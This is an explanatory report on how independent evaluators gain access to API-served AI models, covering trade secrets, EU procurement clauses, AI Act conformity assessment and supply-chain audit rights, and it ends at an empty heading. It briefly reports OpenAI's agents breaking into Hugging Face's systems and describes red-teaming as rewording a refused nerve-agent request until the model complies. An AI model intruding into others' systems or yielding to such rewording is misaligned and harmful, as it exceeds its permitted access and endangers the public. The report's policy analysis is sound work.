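# Independent evaluation of AI models served through an API: contract terms, trade secrets and regulation

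## Who tests AI models and which contracts bind them

An independent evaluator of an AI model is a person or organisation that tests the model, or checks claims about it, without having built or sold it. Evaluators include university researchers, non-profit groups, security firms and government institutes. Most leading models run only on their developers' own computers, so evaluators cannot examine their own copy. Instead, they use an API (application programming interface), through which a customer's program sends inputs to the model and receives outputs. The developer writes the terms of that access, or at least has to agree to them, so what evaluators can learn and share depends partly on contracts.

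### What an API caller sees

A developer trains a model by adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, so outsiders can test the models on their own machines. A developer that serves a model through an API keeps the weights on its servers and charges customers for each use.

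In a typical API call, the customer's program names a model, sends some text and sets a few options. The API returns the model's answer and a count of the tokens (words or fragments of words) to be billed. Many recent models first write a chain of thought, a text in which they work through the problem. According to *Reasoning models*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, OpenAI charges the caller for this text but withholds it, offering a summary on request. In a sample billing record on that page, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning hidden from the caller.

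An ordinary API customer gets almost none of the material that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says a company could choose to show an outsider. That material includes the weights, summaries of the training data and the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives along with the customer's text). It also includes internal test results, logs from the deployed system, records of the computing power used in each training run, and board minutes.

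Many developers use separate programs to filter a model's inputs and outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study those filters apart from the model. If a question about a dangerous virus is refused, the tester often cannot tell whether the model or a filter refused it. The difference matters because a filter can fail or be switched off while the model stays the same. Companies also frequently update their systems without letting outsiders examine them again, according to Brundage and colleagues, so a finding can go out of date without the tester knowing.

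### The parties

The developer trains and serves the model. The supplier sells an AI system to a buyer, which is often a public body. Developer and supplier may be the same company, but a firm that sells a city a tool for sorting benefit claims may instead send every claim to another company's model through an API. The independent evaluator is separate from both.

A regulator is a public authority that enforces a statute, and its powers do not depend on anyone's consent. Government testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute are also part of the state, but they have done much of their work on unreleased models in collaboration with the companies, so their position is closer to an invited evaluator's than to an inspector's.

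### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

Evaluation is the broadest of these terms. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. One example is the time-horizon test by METR, a non-profit research group, which estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. OpenAI included this test among the outside evaluations of its GPT-5 model. OpenAI's later post *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such work as additional evidence for claims about what models can do and how well their safeguards hold. The company therefore sees the outside test as a supplement to an assessment it has already made.

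Red-teaming is a narrower exercise in which the tester acts as an attacker and tries to make the model misbehave or to get past its safeguards, for example by rewording a refused request for a nerve-agent recipe until the model complies. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a related exercise that the company does not count as red-teaming. A panel of experts tried their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model, a version that answers every request, and scored how far its guidance would help a novice. Because this version had no refusals to get past, the experts were measuring what the model could do.

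An audit checks a system, its records or its maker's practices against stated criteria or claims, and may not involve querying the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and METR reviewed it. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose.

The word "audit" has no settled meaning. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, use it for estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, which is an evaluation by the definitions above. Loose usage does little harm in a research paper, but in a contract it can decide what a tester may do, because a right to inspect documents and interview staff does not obviously include a right to send the model ten thousand hostile prompts.

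### Three contracts that may govern a test

The purchase contract binds the supplier and the buyer, and each can enforce it against the other. It may give the buyer a right to have the system checked. Under the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document that public bodies can adopt, the buyer may send in an independent auditor, and a supplier that doesn't correct the identified defects is in default. The auditor, however, works for the buyer and normally has no contract with the supplier. If the supplier refuses access, the buyer has to complain. A developer that is not the supplier has made no promise to the buyer under this contract.

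Public terms of service bind the developer and whoever opens an account, whether a supplier building a product or a graduate student running an experiment. The developer drafts them, and ordinary customers must accept them as written or not use the service. OpenAI's services agreement, as it read in mid-2025, forbade customers to reverse engineer the service, to extract data from it except as the service permits, or to bypass its safety mitigations. It also barred them, with some exceptions, from using outputs to develop competing models. Although the agreement was written for customers in general, its ban on bypassing safety mitigations covers something close to what red-teamers do. A developer can enforce such terms by closing the account or suing. The customer can hold the developer to the service it promised, but that does not amount to a right to test the model.

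A negotiated evaluation agreement binds the developer and an evaluator of its choosing. The evaluator promises confidentiality and may in return get access that ordinary customers don't have. OpenAI reports giving some testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and direct access to the chain of thought. The excerpts OpenAI has published from its agreements call the evaluator "Supplier", because it supplies a service to OpenAI, but the Commission's clauses use that word for the company under scrutiny.

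Either side can in principle enforce a negotiated agreement, but the evaluator is in a weak position to do so because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. An evaluator that sued over a broken promise of access might win and never be invited again. The public can seldom judge how fair the agreement was. The excerpts from OpenAI class the agreement's terms as confidential information, which helps explain why outsiders know so little about such contracts.

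More than one of these contracts can apply to the same test. People affected by a model's decisions are usually not party to any of them, and generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. A regulator that wants access needs authority under legislation.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Evaluators describe the access they received in terms borrowed from software testing. The usual definitions come from Casper and colleagues. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds specific methods to these definitions. The table draws on both sources.

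| Access | What the evaluator can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and read outputs | Ordinary API queries; queries to a helpful-only model |
| Grey-box | Also see or adjust some internal information | Log-probabilities, which show how likely the model judged each possible next token; some activations, the signals inside the network as it handles an input |
| White-box | Examine and alter the whole system | Weights; all activations; gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its result; further training with any objective the evaluator likes |

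Researchers define the levels of access differently. Charnock and colleagues treat viewing the raw chain of thought as a black-box method, while Brundage and colleagues give it as an example of grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues also allow some fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples) under grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning at a higher level. Readers therefore learn little from a report of "grey-box access" unless the evaluator also lists what the developer provided.

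Casper and colleagues add their own category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about the model, such as its source code, training data, documentation and internal test results. A tester might have extensive information of this kind but no way to query the model, or might be able to query it without having any of this information.

An API can also give evaluators more than black-box access. A developer can build an interface that lets evaluators run almost any analysis on the weights without being able to copy them, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. The model stays on the company's servers, but evaluators learn far more than a customer would. Such interfaces remain unusual. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators received only black-box API access.

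### What counts as a trade secret

When developers refuse deeper access, they often give trade secrecy as the reason. The term has a legal definition, and it is narrower than "anything the company would rather not disclose". Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), commonly called the Trade Secrets Directive, information qualifies only if it meets all of these conditions:

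- it is secret, in that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it;
- it has commercial value because it is secret;
- the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

US federal trade secret law is close to the European test. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) requires reasonable measures to protect the information, and independent economic value that comes from others not knowing it and being unable to readily ascertain it by proper means. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has a model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, that splits this test into three elements matching the European ones.

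The weights of a leading closed model would clearly meet this definition, and so would an unpublished training method. A fact that any customer can discover by asking the model a question would probably not meet the first condition. The requirement of reasonable steps also gives a company's lawyers a reason to insist on a non-disclosure agreement, even with an evaluator everybody trusts, because showing training methods to outsiders without any promise of confidentiality would weaken the company's claim that they were secret.

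European Union and United States law both treat reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it, as a lawful way to learn a trade secret, but terms of service that forbid it can still create a legal risk. The EU directive makes an exception where the parties have agreed otherwise, and it treats using or disclosing a trade secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement as unlawful. The United States Code excludes reverse engineering from "improper means" without mentioning such an exception, but a customer who has promised not to do it can still face a claim for breach of contract.

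Confidentiality clauses can also cover much more than trade secrets. The excerpted OpenAI clauses cover the outputs of unreleased models and the evaluator's own work product, whether or not either qualifies as a trade secret under the statute.

### The problem

The company under examination controls most of the evidence about itself. It chooses which version of the model outsiders may query and which records they may read, and it often has a say in what they publish. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved, Goyal and colleagues report. But outside access can also put the company's trade secrets and its customers' privacy at risk. Outsiders have used even ordinary API access to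 extract training data and copy a model's abilities into another model, Goyal and colleagues note, and deeper access exposes more. The logs that would best show how a model behaves in use also contain what customers typed into it, some of it private. An evaluator who works for several developers could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to its competitor. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage this risk with safeguards already common in other industries.

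## Contract clauses that let a supplier assess its own conformity

Under the European Commission's model clauses for public bodies buying high-risk AI, the supplier makes most of the decisions about whether its system meets the contract's requirements. "High-risk" is a category in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, for systems that could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as tools that help decide who gets a welfare payment.

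Public bodies don't have to use the clauses. The European Commission describes them as unfinished and unofficial, and leaves responsibility with whoever adopts them. They are based on terms that the City of Amsterdam wrote in 2018 for buying algorithmic systems. The lawyer Jeroen Naves adapted those terms for AI, and the current version, dated February 2025, is a revision of his draft.

The clauses are a schedule to a larger contract. In *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Naves (2023) warned that the main contract would have to supply terms on acceptance, payment and liability, because his draft had none. The 2025 version still has no acceptance procedure, and its only liability terms are indemnities for certain claims by third parties.

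### Decisions the supplier makes

The clauses define "delivery" as the moment when the supplier tells the buyer that the system meets the agreed conditions and is ready to use, whether or not the buyer agrees. The supplier must finish its testing and hand over its documentation by then, and its duty to keep the system in line with the requirements starts at delivery. A buyer that wants to try the system before accepting it needs an acceptance test in the main contract.

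Article 2 obliges the supplier to identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and to reduce them as far as is technically feasible. Under Article 2.5, the supplier also decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Naves's draft required the supplier to have "reasonably judged" the residual risk acceptable, but the 2025 version leaves out "reasonably". That makes it harder for a buyer to argue that no sensible supplier would have accepted the risk, although the contract law of some countries may imply a similar limit.

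The supplier must also test the system before delivery against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The buyer can insist on a test in its own environment, but the supplier still carries it out.

Article 11 then requires a conformity assessment with three parts. The supplier checks that its quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product) meets the contract's requirements. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies. Finally, it checks that it designed and developed the system as the documentation describes. No outsider takes part, and no step requires a new test of the system. If the supplier never tested for a certain kind of bias, reviewing its own test reports is unlikely to reveal the omission.

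The supplier must repeat the assessment when it makes a "Substantial Modification", but the definition excludes changes that the supplier foresaw or planned in its initial assessment. A supplier that lists regular retraining as a planned change could therefore argue that retraining never requires a new assessment, even when it makes the system worse.

Article 13 requires the supplier to take corrective action immediately if it "considers or has reason to consider" that the system doesn't conform, whether or not the buyer has complained. The words "has reason to consider" help the buyer, because a court could find that the supplier had good reason to act even though it denied there was a problem. Until a court does so, the supplier decides whether the evidence is good enough. The article sets no deadline for answering a complaint and doesn't require the supplier to explain why it rejected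 one.

### What the documentation clauses give an outsider

Some clauses instead help others assess the system. Under Article 4.2, the technical documentation must enable the buyer "or a third party" to assess whether the system complies. An annex lists its required contents, including the design choices, the origin of the training data, the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, and signed and dated test reports. A competent outsider could use this documentation to find many faults, such as a test set with no applicants over 65.

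However, the article has the supplier give the file to the buyer and doesn't entitle any third party to receive it. An optional clause lets the buyer make copies, but only for internal use. Another optional clause, in the article on public registers of AI systems, lets the buyer share the documentation with third parties and publish it. A buyer that wants outside experts to read the file should include that clause, because otherwise the supplier may object that the main contract makes the file confidential. Even with the clause, the experts would be relying on the supplier's account of its own tests.

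The clause on source code is also optional. It belongs to Article 14, which requires the supplier to help the buyer explain individual decisions to the people affected. If the buyer includes the clause, this duty extends to the source code, the data sets and the reasons for choosing a particular model, in order to show how the system reached a particular output. A bias test needs results for many people, so a supplier could argue that Article 14 doesn't entitle the buyer to material for such a test.

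### The audit article

The audit right in Article 20 is the buyer's strongest tool. Once per calendar year, or in connection with a Substantial Modification, the buyer can carry out the audit itself or send in an independent auditor, a term the clauses don't define. The supplier has to provide all the information the buyer requires, explain its risk management, make staff available for interviews and give access to its premises. The article doesn't expressly mention running new tests on the system. Because the list of duties is not exhaustive, a buyer could argue that cooperation includes new tests, but it would be safer to write them into the contract.

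The buyer pays the auditor. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, unless the audit shows that the supplier has failed to meet its obligations. The supplier can't stop work because of a dispute over the fee.

Article 20 imposes no duty of confidentiality on the auditor and gives the supplier no right to remove trade secrets from the report. The buyer may publish the conclusions. A supplier with secrets to protect will probably ask for a confidentiality agreement in the main contract, and the buyer then needs to make sure that the agreement preserves its right to publish.

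After the audit, the buyer or its auditor writes a report on how far the supplier has met its obligations. If the buyer establishes a breach, it sets a reasonable deadline for fixing the defects. A supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default, but the main contract and national law determine the buyer's remedies, such as ending the contract or claiming damages.

The report covers the supplier's obligations "under the Agreement", but the supplier must remedy defects when it has breached its obligations "under this article". Read literally, that means the duties in Article 20, such as cooperating with the auditor, so a supplier could argue that the duty to remedy doesn't cover a biased system. A court might well reject that reading, since it would make most of the audit pointless, but a buyer can avoid the dispute by replacing "this article" with "these clauses". Naves's 2023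 draft has the same wording.

### The light version

The European Commission also publishes a shorter set of clauses for systems that are not high-risk. The Finnish edition, *Mallisopimuslausekkeet muiden kuin suuririskisten tekoälyjärjestelmien julkisia hankintoja varten* (2025), has the same definition of delivery, lets the supplier judge residual risk in the same way, and requires documentation that a third party could use to assess compliance. The supplier must correct a system it has reason to believe doesn't conform, and must provide on request any information needed to demonstrate compliance.

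The light version has no quality management system, conformity assessment or audit article. The buyer loses little without the conformity assessment, since the supplier would have assessed itself. The missing audit article matters more, because the buyer can ask for information but has no express right to interview staff, visit premises or send in an auditor, and no procedure that ends in automatic default.

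The light version is stricter in two respects. It requires the supplier to help the buyer assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and explain individual decisions, while both duties are optional in the high-risk version.

Buyers can combine the two sets of clauses. In its commentary, the Commission suggests including audit mechanisms even for systems that pose no clear risk, according to the law firm Cooley's *Model contractual clauses for AI procurement in the EU*.

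### How the AI Act assigns the assessment

The AI Act will require a conformity assessment whatever the contract says. The duty falls on the "provider", the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. In a public purchase, this is often the supplier. Article 43 determines which procedure the provider must follow. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Germany's accreditation body, explains how the article works.

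Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to public benefits. For every listed use except biometrics, the provider follows the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI, assessing its own conformity without an outside body. Article 11 of the model clauses closely resembles this procedure.

Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may choose to assess their own conformity through internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards that European bodies write to support EU law) or common specifications adopted by the Commission. Otherwise they must follow Annex VII, under which a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that a national authority has approved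 to carry out such assessments. It can require further tests or run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it.

| | Who decides that the system conforms | Outside check before use | Outside check during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk model clauses | Supplier | None, unless the main contract adds one | Audit for the buyer, once a year or after a Substantial Modification |
| Light model clauses | Supplier | None, unless the main contract adds one | Information on request; no audit article |
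| AI Act, Annex VI | Provider | None | None in the procedure itself; regulators have separate powers |
| AI Act, Annex VII | Notified body | Quality system and technical documentation | Continuing checks on the quality system |

Annex VII also has weaknesses. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the use of private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. The law requires a notified body to be impartial and independent, but one that is too strict may lose customers.

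None of these duties applies to the systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026. Until then, a city's power to check a benefits tool comes largely from its contract and from other laws, such as data protection and discrimination law.

The provider can also help decide whether the high-risk rules apply at all. According to the law firm Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* (2026), a provider may declare that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it should exclude many tools for scoring benefit applicants.

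### The case for letting suppliers assess themselves

The supplier knows the system best because it has the development records and the engineers, and can test the system at every stage. A city's purchasing office may not employ anyone who can read a test report, and outside assessors would need paid time to learn what the supplier already knows.

The legislators' reasons for the 2026 delay support the argument about cost. They found that late technical standards and slow progress on national assessment systems had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Requiring a notified body for every AI system in Annex III would have increased demand for assessors while the national assessment systems were still incomplete.

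Even the light clauses may be too demanding for many purchases. In *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, the lawyer Alex Wall gives the example of a tool that drafts marketing text without using personal data, where the worst likely outcome is a poor campaign. He also argues that a supplier can use an existing certificate, such as ISO 9001, to show that its quality system is sound. An outside auditor issues that certificate, but it covers the company's procedures and can't show whether a particular AI system treats people fairly.

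Self-assessment also leaves responsibility with the supplier. Article 9 of the high-risk clauses requires the system to comply from delivery until the contract ends, so a favourable self-assessment does not excuse a system that fails. This is a good argument for self-assessment where the contract sets a measurable requirement, but a weaker one where the requirement is an "appropriate" level of accuracy, or a level of risk that the supplier itself finds acceptable. The supplier's indemnity only partly makes up for this weakness, because it covers third-party claims over intellectual property, data protection "or equivalent rights", and does not name discrimination.

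Product safety law offers defenders of self-assessment for high-risk AI less support than it seems to. The EU has long let manufacturers of many products assess themselves and has required outside assessors mainly for more dangerous ones. But an AI safety component in a machine or medical device counts as high-risk only if the law on that product requires a third-party assessment. Some of those laws let the manufacturer avoid the outside assessor by applying harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, the 2026 regulation allows this only if the standards applied also cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. By contrast, the supplier of a benefits tool may assess itself without applying any harmonised standard. Compared with product law, the Act is therefore unusually lenient towards most systems in Annex III.

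### Sanchez-Graells's criticism

In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Albert Sanchez-Graells, a procurement law specialist at the University of Bristol, criticises the 2025 clauses for lacking substance. His main example is Article 8, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which he calls "an empty shell". Article 8 refers to Annex G for the required accuracy, but Annex G contains only an instruction to describe it. Annex H, on robustness and security, is almost as bare. He expects buyers who want ready-to-use clauses to be disappointed.

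In his fuller criticism, from 2023, he argued that Naves's draft left so much blank that the real requirements would come from technical standards or negotiation with suppliers. He doubted that the standards bodies would protect the public well. Few buyers have the expertise to write their own requirements, and those that do have little need for model clauses. He also expected most purchases to use the light version, and complained that it lacked rules on quality management, conformity assessment, corrective action and audit.

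Some of this no longer fits the current text. The light version now requires corrective action. In the high-risk version, quality management and conformity assessment are now mandatory, so Sanchez-Graells goes too far when he writes that nothing has really changed. His main objection still largely stands, though, because the new standard provisions require the supplier to assess its own conformity with requirements that are still blank.

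Sanchez-Graells's objections to self-assessment itself concern the AI Act as first proposed and the way public bodies buy technology, not the clauses. In material that accompanies Sanchez-Graells (2024), in *Public Procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that buyers with little technical knowledge will in practice leave the assessment to the supplier. Buyers with that knowledge are not independent, because they want to use the system. For example, a city that has announced a new benefits tool and trained its staff on it has reason to hope that an audit finds no problems.

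Sanchez-Graells doubts that private certification would solve the problem, because certifiers would apply the same privately written standards. EU procurement rules also require buyers to accept other proof in place of a certificate. He proposes a new independent authority to set the requirements and approve each public body's decision to adopt a system. This would address the buyer's conflict of interest more fully than better clauses can, but it would require legislation and staff, and could slow purchases of harmless software. Until such an authority exists, a city can still change its own contracts.

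### A worked example: bias in a benefits tool

Suppose a city buys a tool that reads applications for housing benefit and refers some of them for a fraud check. The city uses the high-risk clauses and requires in Annex G that the tool make the right recommendation in at least 90% of cases. The supplier's tests show 94%, with similar results for men and women and for different age groups. The supplier judges the residual risk acceptable, completes its conformity assessment and announces delivery.

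A year later the city lets a university team test the tool. The team writes 2,000 pairs of invented applications. The two applications in each pair differ only in the applicant's place of birth, which is local in one and foreign in the other. The tool refers 240 of the locally born applicants (12%) and 360 of the foreign-born applicants (18%) for a fraud check. The supplier's file contains no comparison by place of birth.

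Invented applications also avoid a legal obstacle. The 2026 regulation allows organisations that use AI systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. One condition is that no other party gets access to the data. The city could run such an analysis itself, but this permission wouldn't allow it to give the records to the university.

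The team has evidence, but the contract gives it no power. It can tell the city, which decides whether to pass the finding on to the supplier. The supplier then decides whether the finding gives it "reason to consider" that the tool doesn't conform. The supplier could reply that the tool exceeds the accuracy the city asked for, that invented applications are unlike real ones, and that it has already judged the remaining risk acceptable. The city could answer that Article 3 requires the supplier to examine its data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The supplier would probably say it did, and point to its results for sex and age.

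The city can then use its audit right, if it hasn't done so that year, and could appoint the university team as auditor at the city's expense. Under Article 20 the city, not the auditor, establishes whether the supplier is in breach, and it can set a deadline for correction. The supplier may still refuse, relying on the words "under this article", and a court may have to decide. Meanwhile, the tool can keep referring foreign-born applicants more often unless the city stops using it.

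The finding can have an effect, but only if the city pursues it and is prepared to pay for an audit and perhaps a lawsuit.

### Redrafting the corrective-action clause

The decisive clause is Article 13, because it leaves the supplier to judge the evidence against its own system. A redrafted version could read:

> 1. A party that receives outside evidence that the system does not conform shall send that evidence to the other party within five working days.
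> 2. Paragraphs 3 to 5 apply if the evidence comes from an evaluator with no financial interest in the supplier or its competitors, and the evaluator has described the test well enough for others to repeat it.
> 3. Within twenty working days the supplier shall either correct the system or give the buyer written reasons for disputing the finding, together with its own test results.
> 4. If the supplier disputes the finding, an auditor whom both parties named in this contract shall repeat the test on the version in use. The auditor's result binds both parties unless a court decides otherwise. The supplier may not rely on its own assessments under Articles 2.5 and 11 to reject that result.
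> 5. If the auditor confirms the finding, the supplier shall pay for the repeated test and correct the defect by the date the auditor sets. A supplier that misses that date is in default. If the auditor does not confirm the finding, the buyer shall pay for the repeated test. The repeated test does not count as the buyer's yearly audit.

Under this wording, the supplier can still contest an outside report, but only with evidence and by a deadline, and someone other than the supplier settles the disagreement. The supplier needs this right because outsiders make mistakes too, and a competitor might pay for a damaging test. The contract should name the auditor, because the parties will find it much harder to agree on one once they are in dispute.

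The auditor also needs a requirement to test against, which the blank annex that Sanchez-Graells criticises does not provide. If Annex G requires only 90% overall accuracy, the auditor could confirm the gap between the two groups but could not call it a breach. The city could add a requirement that referral rates for otherwise identical applications must not differ by more than three percentage points because of place of birth.

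The university's measured gap of six points would exceed that limit. If the two groups of 2,000 applications are treated as separate random samples, the 95% margin of error is about 2.2 points, so the true gap for applications of this kind is probably between 3.8 and 8.2 points. With 500 pairs, the margin would be about 4.5 points, and a six-point gap would not reliably show a breach. The contract should set a minimum sample size or require the whole 95% range to lie above the limit.

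A supplier may charge more for accepting these terms, or decline to bid. The city can reduce that risk by using the terms only for systems that affect people's rights, and by stating the limits in the tender so that every bidder accounts for them in its price.

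## Audit rights when the system runs on another company's model

A company that supplies a city with a tool for reading benefits applications often doesn't own the model the tool uses. Its software may add instructions and some of the city's rules to each application, then send the text to a large developer's model. The city's right to audit the supplier doesn't bind that developer. The developer's contract with the supplier may offer only the access that any API customer gets, in which case the supplier can't give the city more than that.

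The Society for Computers & Law's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses*, a set of sample clauses from October 2024, predicts in its introduction that a company integrating someone else's AI system will refuse to promise more than that system's provider has promised it.

Many suppliers rent a model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. Such a supplier has a contract with the cloud company but may have none with the model's developer (Schnurr, 2026, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*).

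### What Article 25(4) requires

Article 25(4) of the AI Act addresses part of this problem. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company whose tools, services or components it uses, including models. The agreement must specify the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Companies that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many tasks and be built into many systems.

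For example, the provider of a benefits tool must document how accurate the tool is for the groups of people it will assess. The provider could therefore ask the developer whether the model performs worse on some kinds of text, such as applications in imperfect English.

The Act requires the developer's assistance to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art" but doesn't list the information the developer must give. "Technical access" could mean an ordinary API account, a separate test environment or something close to the weights. Recital 88, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that sharing should not compromise the developer's intellectual property or trade secrets, but it doesn't settle who decides whether a particular test result is a secret. Article 25(4) also provides no procedure for when a developer offers its standard terms and declines to negotiate.

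The assistance goes to the provider, and neither the buyer nor its auditor can claim it. An auditor can see what the developer disclosed only if the purchase contract entitles it to and the developer's confidentiality terms allow the supplier to share it. For the systems listed in Annex III, including benefits tools, the duty starts only in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

A buyer can itself become the provider. If a city starts using a general-purpose chatbot to sort benefit claims, it has probably changed the system's intended purpose and taken on the provider's duties. The original provider must then cooperate directly with the city, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

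The article allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, to recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements. It doesn't appear to have done so by early December 2026. The Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 25 (European Commission, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk*), which the Commission promised for 2026 (MLex, *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*, 2025). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 24 November 2026) reported a draft template for fundamental rights assessments, which was promised at the same time as the guidelines, but didn't mention the guidelines or any model terms.

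The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use*, which also covers cloud computing contracts, offers terms for similar problems. The Commission's procurement clauses don't fill the gap, because they govern the buyer and the supplier, not the company whose model the supplier uses.

### What Article 53(1)(b) adds

Article 53(1)(b) requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems, whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system. The documentation should enable those companies to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own duties under the Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The supplier of a benefits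 tool can therefore rely on Article 53(1)(b) well before Article 25(4) applies.

The duty is subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information, again without a test for what a developer may withhold. The Act does specify the minimum contents in Annex XII, including the model's intended tasks, its architecture, the format of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data.

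Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, compares this documentation to model cards, a format proposed in 2019 that includes test results for different groups of people. But Annex XII has no item for test results, so a developer could complete every item without revealing how its model treats foreign-born applicants. Teichmann's conclusion that the Act ensures companies building on a model receive the information they need is therefore too optimistic. He is more convincing when he says that the arrangement depends heavily on the quality of the developer's documentation.

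Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models have made a fuller commitment to keep their documentation up to date. The code still aims to preserve "appropriate levels of confidentiality", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires a model's provider to give information to firms that build products on the model, but it gives nobody a right to audit the model. A city that buys a finished tool has to ask its supplier for the documentation. Some advice to small businesses makes the right to information sound wider than it is. Heaton (2026), in *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier*, describes a duty to hand information down to "businesses like yours", which is correct only if the business builds a product on someone else's model.

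### The CERRE study and the developers' objections

Schnurr wrote his study for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, which published it in June 2026. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series, and Microsoft sells access to other companies' models, so it has an interest in how the duties are divided. According to the study, its views are the author's alone.

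Schnurr's main finding is that Article 25(4) fits badly with the way companies buy AI. The article mentions only agreements between the provider of the high-risk system and each of its suppliers. Read literally, it would require the provider of a benefits tool to negotiate with the cloud company, the developer and everyone else whose service the tool uses. The provider may not know who they all are. An AI agent might select a web service while running, and the owner of that service would not know that it had become part of a high-risk system.

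He therefore proposes that information follow the existing contracts. The developer would inform the cloud company, which would inform the supplier. Only companies with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system would have duties under Article 25(4). He admits that the article largely does not cover the earlier links in the chain, where each company would depend on what it had negotiated with the one before it.

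This is a serious weakness for an auditor, because if the developer promised the cloud company nothing about bias testing, the cloud company has no such promise to pass on, and on Schnurr's reading, the developer owes the supplier no duty. His proposal is more practical than a separate agreement with every company, but it needs rules for those earlier links in the supply chain, which he leaves to future guidance.

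The study also sets out objections that developers can raise, including the number of requests. A developer with many customers could receive so many broad or speculative requests that its answers to the useful ones would be delayed. Schnurr would let developers refuse any request that isn't necessary for a specific duty under the Act, but would consider wider requests justified where the model has more influence on the system's risks. By that measure, developers should have to answer more questions about a model that recommends fraud checks than about one that corrects spelling.

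The other objection is confidentiality. Developers may regard performance figures as commercially sensitive, and details of security weaknesses could help attackers. Schnurr suggests publishing general information, sharing more sensitive material under non-disclosure agreements, and reserving the most sensitive for a regulator or a trusted private body. That body could check the developer's records and tell the supplier whether they support the supplier's compliance, without disclosing the records themselves. Article 25(4) does not itself provide a basis for this, but he thinks the parties could arrange it with a private body by contract. Sending the information to a regulator instead of the supplier would change who is owed the information, and he thinks that would need official guidance.

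A developer with many customers has good reason not to let each one send its own auditor, but the number of customers is a weak reason to withhold a test report that it could write once and give to all of them. Confidentiality is a strong reason to withhold weights and details of unpatched vulnerabilities, but a much weaker reason to withhold error rates that any customer could measure by sending the model enough questions.

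Schnurr would also let developers exclude high-risk uses in their terms. He warns that they might otherwise withdraw their models from high-risk fields such as medicine, though he gives no example of a company doing so. The exclusion wouldn't protect a developer that had a contract concerning the high-risk system and had knowingly accepted that use, for instance by advertising its model for it. One sentence in the terms of service could still leave a supplier without help, and a buyer would struggle to prove what the developer knew. A city should ask bidders whether the terms of the model they use permit the intended purpose.

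### Wording that passes duties down the chain

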